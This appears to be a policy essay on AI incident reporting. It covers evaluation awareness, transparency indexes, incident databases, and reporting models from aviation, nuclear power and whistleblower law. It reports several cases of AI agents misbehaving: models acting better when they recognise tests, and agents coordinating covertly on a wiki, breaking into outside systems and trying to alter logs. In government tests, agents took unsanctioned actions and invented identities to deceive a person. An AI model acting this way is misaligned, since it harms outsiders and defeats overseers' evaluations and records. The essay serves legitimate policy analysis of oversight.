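A developer can run its tests properly, publish every result, and still give a wrong picture if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The term implies only that signs of a test can affect the model's output, not that the model is conscious.

Let *a* be the share of test runs that the model recognises as tests. If it misbehaves at rate *b* in the other runs and at rate *c* in those it recognises, the developer will measure

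(1 − *a*) × *b* + *a* × *c*.

For example, a model might misbehave in 2 per cent of the runs it believes are real use and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 9 per cent of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 1.82 per cent, which is close enough to the rate in real use. If it recognises 60 per cent, the developer will measure 0.8 per cent, less than half the rate in real use.

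The developer could correct for this if it knew *a*. Companies typically use another AI model to search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test", according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 reported such remarks in about 9 per cent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. But this method measures only awareness that a model puts into words.

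Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights are public, comparing what the models wrote with their internal activity. For each model they built probes, which are simple calculations on the internal activity that score how much a prompt resembles a test. Given one test question and one message from an ordinary user, each model's best probe picked out the test question more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet when the researchers used GPT-5.4 to read 3,000 responses from each model to questions from an honesty test, it found no sign that the model was aware of being tested in at least 93.9 per cent of them. Models were also hardly more likely to mention a test when answering the questions with the most test-like scores than when answering others.

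This is good evidence that counting remarks can miss something, but it doesn't show how much. Benchmark questions differ in style from casual messages, so the probe may have partly detected style. The researchers also told GPT-5.4 to choose the lower score when in doubt, and the six models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Researchers also disagree about how much awareness changes behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got higher safety scores. But awareness may not have caused the refusals, since an obviously harmful request may prompt both the refusal and the remark. Experiments that intervene in the model are more informative. According to the card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed the internal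 signs of awareness in Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some bad behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but little change elsewhere. Other researchers added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the answers.

The error in most published rates is probably modest for now, but nobody can put a reliable upper limit on it. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a formal alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness of testing is more common than the company believes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimated that model's awareness of testing. It adds that many of the AI evaluators came from the same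 family as the model they were judging, so they may share its blind spots.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and believe that a real environment is a test. In the four Anthropic incidents, Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes it is being tested may be less likely to help a criminal, but more willing to attack a computer that turns out to be real.

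### Scoring companies on openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much AI companies disclose about their main models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its risks; and its use after release. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and collected the information themselves for six that didn't.

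The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues attribute this to companies wanting to avoid a very low score but having little reason to earn a high one.

The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the decline in openness to an unknown extent, because the criteria changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original indicators. It also included secretive companies that earlier editions hadn't scored. These new entrants don't account for the whole fall, since Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

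The index is a poor guide to whether a company reports its failures. A developer can earn points for describing its training data and energy use, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models are safer than Anthropic's. Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish safety test results but often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that developers report safety benchmarks less consistently than ability benchmarks, and for fewer models.

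### Incident databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where investigators publish detailed accident reports so that the whole industry can learn from them. Anyone can submit an article about an alleged harm or near harm through a web form. Editors review the submissions and group articles about the same event. By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 articles, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

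*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that in May 2024 seven submitters, counting all anonymous ones as one, accounted for more than 70 per cent of recorded incidents. The most common sources were American and British publications, led by *The Guardian*. A harm that only a local newspaper in Indonesia covered would be much less likely to be recorded.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to process news articles, summarise each event and classify whether it counts as an incident. It recorded 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026 and had recently averaged more than 300 a month. At 300 a month, it would record 3,600 in a year, about ten times the AI Incident Database's 362 for 2025. The totals differ this much because they depend heavily on how each project defines and collects incidents. For the same reason,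 the 55 per cent rise in the AI Incident Database's total, from 233 in 2024, could reflect more failures, more press coverage or more work by its editors.

Automation also introduces new errors. On 6 September 2026 the monitor's entry on the German wiki incident, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination*, dated it to spring 2024, two years too early. The headline on the Reuters article had "this spring", so the software may have supplied the wrong year. The OECD may have since corrected the entry. Anyone using the uncorrected data to study trends would place swarms of autonomous agents in 2024, when no company had them.

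The entry also stated as fact that OpenAI had known for weeks, a claim Reuters had attributed to two unnamed people. It classed the event as an incident on the grounds that unauthorised control of a website harms property, although the event is a poor fit for the EU's legal definition of a serious incident. The OECD labels such text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view, but a researcher who downloads thousands of entries is unlikely to check each one against the original article.

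Neither database could have included the wiki incident before the press reported it. The January break-in by Opus 4.6 stayed out of the news for eight months. The databases may never include near misses inside a company, gradual changes in an agent's permissions, or medical software errors that look like a doctor's mistake. Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between independent lists, wouldn't reveal how many events are missing, because both databases depend on the press.

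Developers could fill some gaps by adding their own accounts. The AI Incident Database has tracked public responses from developers and operators since 2023, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have received one. Richards and colleagues found that well-known technology companies often gave no formal response, even when it was widely known that their systems were involved.

Critics of the database argue that news articles rarely contain enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the same failure. Richards and colleagues largely accept this, and instead use the entries to study how companies and lawmakers react to harm. They mention one analysis of public reports that did yield detailed lessons, about the first crash in which an automated vehicle killed a pedestrian. It identified 24 sources of risk, from the car's technology to the company's culture. Most of that detail was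 available because government investigators had examined the crash and published their findings.

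## What makes reporting work better, and would it work for AI?

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hillside on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Two months earlier, a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash, but United shared this only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

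### Reports to a body that can't punish

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report to ASRS voluntarily. NASA has no power to fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA has that power, but it waives both penalties for someone who has reported a violation to NASA, on four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
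- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they should have known about it.

Two analysts read each report within five working days and may call the reporter for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original. In 2012 the programme's director said it had never violated a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports (NBAA 2012).

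ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Some of the growth comes from other protected programmes that send it copies of their reports. According to *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012), one of these programmes, for air traffic controllers, brought in far more reports than controllers had sent before.

We can't tell from the number of reports whether flying has become safer. The number fell 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the reports as a valid statistical sample. They are more useful for finding particular hazards. By the end of 2023 NASA had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA can't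 order such changes, so it depends on the airport or the FAA to act.

A similar waiver would do less for an AI engineer than for a pilot. A suspended pilot can't fly, but an engineer needs no licence and probably worries more about the employer than about the regulator. The waiver would have to protect the company, and waivers for companies have a weaker record. When the US Environmental Protection Agency waived part of its fines for companies that reported their own violations, most of the reports were about paperwork.

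Anonymity would also be harder to preserve for AI developers than for pilots, because only a handful of companies could have sent a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board, while a report about a confusing runway could have come from any of thousands of pilots.

ASRS does not protect people who report accidents. An AI version with the same exclusion would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might have covered the message board that a team at OpenAI noticed about six weeks earlier. Warning other developers then could have helped. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI's public announcement prompted it to review old tests.

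### Did Danish reports really rise from 15 to 980?

Denmark went further than the United States by requiring reports as well as protecting them. Under a law that took effect in August 2001, aviation staff can be fined for not reporting an incident. In return, they can't be prosecuted or disciplined on the basis of a report they file within 72 hours. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* lists the exceptions, which include accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom of information law, and an official who reveals a reporter's identity can be punished.

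In the first year under the new law, Danish air traffic controllers reported 40 to 50 losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. That was roughly triple the 15 they reported the year before. They filed 980 reports in total that first year, and most of the other 930 or so described events that controllers had not previously reported at all. The best-known comparison is between the 980 and the 15, which both appear in an account by GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, but the 15 includes only losses of separation.

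Pilots already had a reporting system before the law, which makes it easier to compare their reporting before and after. Their reports rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). That is a large improvement, though much smaller than the one for controllers.

The law introduced a duty, immunity and confidentiality together, so we can't tell from the increase which of them mattered most. An earlier episode suggests that confidentiality was important. Christensen (2007) recounts in *Learning from Incidents* that the Danish aviation authority had to reveal the contents of reports under freedom of information law in 1997, and that it received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern elsewhere, with reports dropping sharply or stopping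 when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who wrote them.

There is also some evidence that the Danish reports made flying safer. Among private pilots, reported runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission, rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003. The authority traced the problem mainly to leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. It had begun a safety campaign in autumn 2002, and by 2006 reported incursions had fallen to nine. Pilots might have become less willing to report incursions, but the authority still received about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year, so a real improvement seems more likely.

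Part of the Danish system depends on two people seeing the same event. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if they report it too, so staying silent is risky whenever someone else might report. AI law could use the same principle when an AI agent enters another company's systems, since that company may report it first. But when an event happens inside a developer's own network, the only other witnesses are usually the developer's employees.

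A promise of leniency may also need to be written into law. New Zealand's aviation authority tried to punish only reckless behaviour, but the law still made carelessness an offence. The authority believed this was why many people hesitated to report. AI developers would have similar doubts about an informal promise from the AI Office if the law still allowed fines.

### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

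American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects their plants, as does the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Around 2010, when the country had 104 reactors, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each site every two years. Many of them were engineers on loan from other utilities, so they knew what a well-run plant looked like and where problems could go unnoticed.

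INPO graded every plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president read out the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a closed room, and any executive whose plant had a very poor grade had to explain it on the spot. Plants with better grades also paid less for insurance. The public never saw the grades, but INPO told the NRC about serious problems.

The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, suggests why rivals accepted this. One serious accident could turn the public against every nuclear plant, so each utility had a stake in how the worst plant was run. Most utilities also served separate regions, so they had little to lose by teaching each other.

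INPO's record is good but hard to interpret. Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding. Research at MIT in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and no comparable group of American plants operated without INPO.

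The regulator's power also mattered. From 1984, INPO repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about safety problems, including staff sleeping on duty, but the owner's response didn't satisfy INPO. Real change came after the NRC shut the plant down and an INPO panel condemned the owner's restart plan. Several executives lost their jobs.

New nuclear companies have been less willing to join. Of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers in April 2026, although another hoped to join that year. Some newcomers said it was too early to commit, and a former NRC official told Camacho that start-ups question any cost that doesn't directly help them make money. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* mentions other difficulties for oil companies, namely competition law, trade secrets and the variety of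 drilling methods.

AI developers resemble nuclear utilities in that there are few of them and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. In most other ways they are closer to the start-ups. They compete for the same customers and staff, their technology changes within months, and an engineer on loan from a rival would learn valuable secrets. Peer review might work for a narrow subject such as the design of closed test environments, but a full inspection of a rival's unreleased models seems unrealistic.

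Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a less intrusive version. Developers would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with one another, but send details of how they train their models only to governments. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. This would give companies a reason to join, but a company could contribute very little and still read everything unless somebody checked the quality of what it sent. The two kinds of information would also be hard to separate, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, because a method for making a model safer may also make it more capable.

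Self-policing can also become an excuse for weaker regulation. The NRC's chair has defended a plan for fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If a government did the same for AI, it would lose its independent check on companies just when it depended most on their word.

### Inspectors, recorders and government tests

In addition to making visits, the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They can walk around, read records and talk to staff every day. They don't have to wait for the operator to decide that something is reportable, but they can still miss problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate through about six inches (15 cm) of steel in the reactor's lid before workers found the hole in 2002, although resident inspectors had been there throughout.

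Resident inspectors would be cheap for AI because there are so few large developers. Placing two at each of five companies would take ten people. The main difficulty would be hiring staff who could understand the work, keep its secrets and resist offers from the companies they were inspecting. The nearest thing to a trial so far is the six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI, and the company chose to let them in. A permanent inspector with a legal right of access could have asked about the message board in May, but only after hearing about it from somebody or reading an alert.

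Flight recorders provide evidence even when nobody is willing or able to describe what happened. An AI developer's logs could do the same if agents couldn't easily alter them, just as pilots can't easily alter a flight recorder. OpenAI's investigators found that some agents had tried to alter logs. Copying each entry at once to a system that agents can't reach would help. A developer could also send the regulator a daily cryptographic hash of its logs, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. The hash wouldn't reveal what the logs contain, but the regulator could later use it to check that they were unchanged, though not that the entries were true in the first place.

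Logs are most useful if investigators know what else to collect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of incidents into three kinds: faults in the system, such as its training or standing instructions; circumstances, such as an unclear task or a badly restricted tool; and the agent's errors in interpreting information or choosing actions. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

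The German wiki shows why all three kinds of evidence matter. Logs would show what the agents wrote and whether they had read other agents' messages first. Information about their web browser would show whether anything was supposed to stop them from posting. Training records might show whether the developer had accidentally rewarded cheating. Ezell and colleagues also warn that if developers penalise a model for writing down plans to cheat, it may learn to hide them, so even a complete log of its written reasoning could mislead.

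Governments can also test models themselves. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 122 runs of one hacking challenge with models from several developers. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose filters against hacking had been switched off. According to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026), one agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to trick a person into approving it.

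This is some of the strongest evidence for any of the designs, because a public body saw the behaviour first-hand and published it. But the developers had agreed to give AISI access, and it saw the models only in its own tests. The tests also created some of the danger they were meant to measure, because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. A government that tests powerful agents needs a way to report its own incidents too.

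Outside researchers found the wiki, and they cost a regulator almost nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends "safe harbors" for them, meaning legal protection for people who test models in good faith. This would help most with released models, and not much with models that outsiders can't reach, unless those models' agents leave traces on the open internet.

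### Employees who speak up

Employees are usually the only people outside management who see what happens inside a developer. Laws can protect them from retaliation, offer them payment for information, or both.

There is reasonable evidence that paying whistleblowers helps expose fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. People who reveal fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and health care companies do a lot of business with the government. The industries differ in other ways, so the awards may not explain the whole gap.

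Awards would be harder to design for AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act offers an award. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a similar award would be at most $300,000 for each violation, and a senior AI researcher could put far more than that at risk by leaving. Under the EU AI Act, 10 per cent of a €300 million fine would be €30 million. A share of a fine is worth nothing if the event broke no law, as may be true of the wiki, so awards suit deliberate concealment better than near misses.

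SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain colleagues. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed strange posts on a website might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee, but only for reports of suspected breaches of law.

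The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to tell the employee who made a report, every month, what they are doing about it. Their officers and directors must receive regular summaries. These rules address employees' sense that reporting is futile and the problem of leaders being uninformed, as they were at General Motors, but they don't guarantee that directors will act.

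In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. EU whistleblower protection has covered such reports since August 2026, but many of the people who build the leading models work in the United States. An EU law probably could not protect an engineer in San Francisco from being fired.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises ideas from a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025. They included protecting employees who report hazards before anybody is hurt, voiding non-disclosure agreements that companies use to stop such reports, and creating routes for raising concerns outside the normal chain of command. These measures would close gaps, but the participants did not formally agree on them, and nobody has yet tested under an AI law how many more people would come forward. Several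 people at OpenAI did speak about the wiki, but they spoke to journalists.

### What reformers want for AI

Arnold and Llerena would have companies report events that are likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risk. These would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Companies would have to report the theft of a model even if nobody had been hurt. In return, most reports would be short.

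In a first notice, a developer might say only that an agent had entered another company's computers. The developer would later explain how it happened, how long detection took, and how it planned to resume testing safely. Arnold and Llerena also want the developer to say whether it had seen similar incidents before. If the law had required OpenAI to answer that question in August, and the people preparing the answer had known about the wiki, OpenAI would have had to mention it or make a false statement to the authorities.

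They also want regular reports on internal models, with minimum standards for the risk assessments behind them. METR has pointed out that fixed reporting dates would remove the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

Agencies would need the power to update the rules and to investigate, because they often won't know which details matter until after an incident. Arnold and Llerena also propose letting governments share reports with allies and warn companies that have the same weakness. The table compares the evidence for these and other proposals.

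| Proposal | Best evidence | How far it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wider triggers, shorter reports | NHTSA found faults in automated vehicles from crash reports that didn't have to establish a cause | Fairly well, though a crash is easier to recognise than misbehaviour by an agent |
| Regular reports on internal models | California already requires summaries, but they are confidential | Unknown: nobody outside can judge the results |
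| First notice, then details | Listed companies already report cyber-attacks in stages | Well: the EU Code uses the same method |
| Required logs and root-cause analysis | Fuller transcripts greatly strengthened the outside investigation at OpenAI | Directly, but from one case |
| Powers to investigate | Four crash reports led NHTSA to more cases because it could demand data | Fairly well, if the agency has technical staff |
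| Sharing with allies | The United States briefed Britain on the cryptographic weaknesses found by AI | Directly, but companies had little reason to hide that discovery |
| Confidential near-miss reports with immunity | Danish pilots' reports rose by more than 75 per cent | By analogy: the law protected individuals, not companies |
| Peer review | INPO's long record in nuclear power | By a weak analogy: AI developers are direct rivals |
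| Government testing | AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions | Directly, for models that developers hand over |
| Awards for whistleblowers | Employees exposed more fraud in health care | By analogy: many AI incidents may lead to no fine |

### Objections

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that broad reporting rules can burden companies and still "not produce information that's all that useful". He would rather focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The millions of reports filed by American banks show that broad rules can have this result.

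AISI's test gives a rough idea of the possible workload. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, all in ten of its 122 runs. Averaged over all 122, that rate would give a developer about 156 actions to report for every 1,000 similar runs. If a short notice took an hour, 156 would take one person about four weeks. If each action required a 40-hour investigation and report, the total would be 6,240 hours, or a year's work for three to four full-time staff. This supports short reports for most events. The true burden could be much lower, since developers don't normally connect hacking tests to the internet, or higher if they also had to report misbehaviour in everyday use.

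Thierer also warns that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, which wants a national incident database, replies that a company can use its participation to show a court that it acted responsibly. That is true only if the company responded well to the reports, because a report of a warning it ignored would help the other side. A law could bar the report itself as evidence but still let people prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Companies would then have less reason to fear writing candid reports, and victims could still seek compensation.

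Leaks are a more serious objection for AI than for aviation, because spies are more likely to want details of an agent's escape or an unreleased model than a pilot's account of a missed instruction. ASRS's clean record is therefore only mildly reassuring. Kolt and colleagues would require any body that receives reports to have strong information security. Some evidence could also stay with the developer if an inspector read the logs on the company's premises and took away only the findings.

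A burden that OpenAI would hardly notice might be serious for a company with 20 employees. Existing American laws address this with thresholds for computing power and revenue, but these can become outdated if smaller companies learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. Bommasani and colleagues recommend revising the thresholds over time and, if necessary, basing them on different measures. A short notice with a standard form and no fee would also be easy for a small company to file.

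Some companies may gain from stricter rules. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame the whole industry for harm done by its least responsible company. Careful developers therefore have a reason to support reporting, though a weaker one if they fear that closer monitoring will make their own figures look worse.

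### Immunity and the public's right to know

Denmark obtained more reports partly by limiting what the public can see. Citizens can read an anonymised annual report, but they can't look up a particular air traffic controller's mistakes. This confidentiality is easy to defend when it protects an individual and the reports are used to improve training or procedures, but harder to defend when it protects a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Customers, investors and voters have good reasons to ask which developer lost control of its AI agents.

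One compromise is to treat events differently depending on whether they affect outsiders. A developer that promptly reported a near miss inside its own network would get confidentiality and protection from fines for the event itself. If an agent reached an outsider's systems, the developer would have to tell the victim and publish a brief notice under its own name, though it could withhold details that would help attackers. A developer that had acted recklessly or lied in the report would lose its protection. Under these rules, the message board inside OpenAI could have stayed confidential at first, but the break-in at Hugging Face and the posts on the German wiki would have become public.

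Companies would still have a reason to describe borderline events as internal, so somebody would have to check a sample of reports against the logs. The protection could also be too generous if it covered the same failure repeatedly. The FAA limits its waiver by withdrawing it from a pilot for five years after finding a violation. An AI regulator could similarly withdraw protection from a developer that reported a weakness and then failed to fix it.

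Keeping aviation's near-miss reports confidential is acceptable partly because independent bodies with access to flight recorders investigate accidents in public. No permanent body does this for AI. If legislators copied only aviation's confidential reporting, the public would know less about AI failures than it does about plane crashes.
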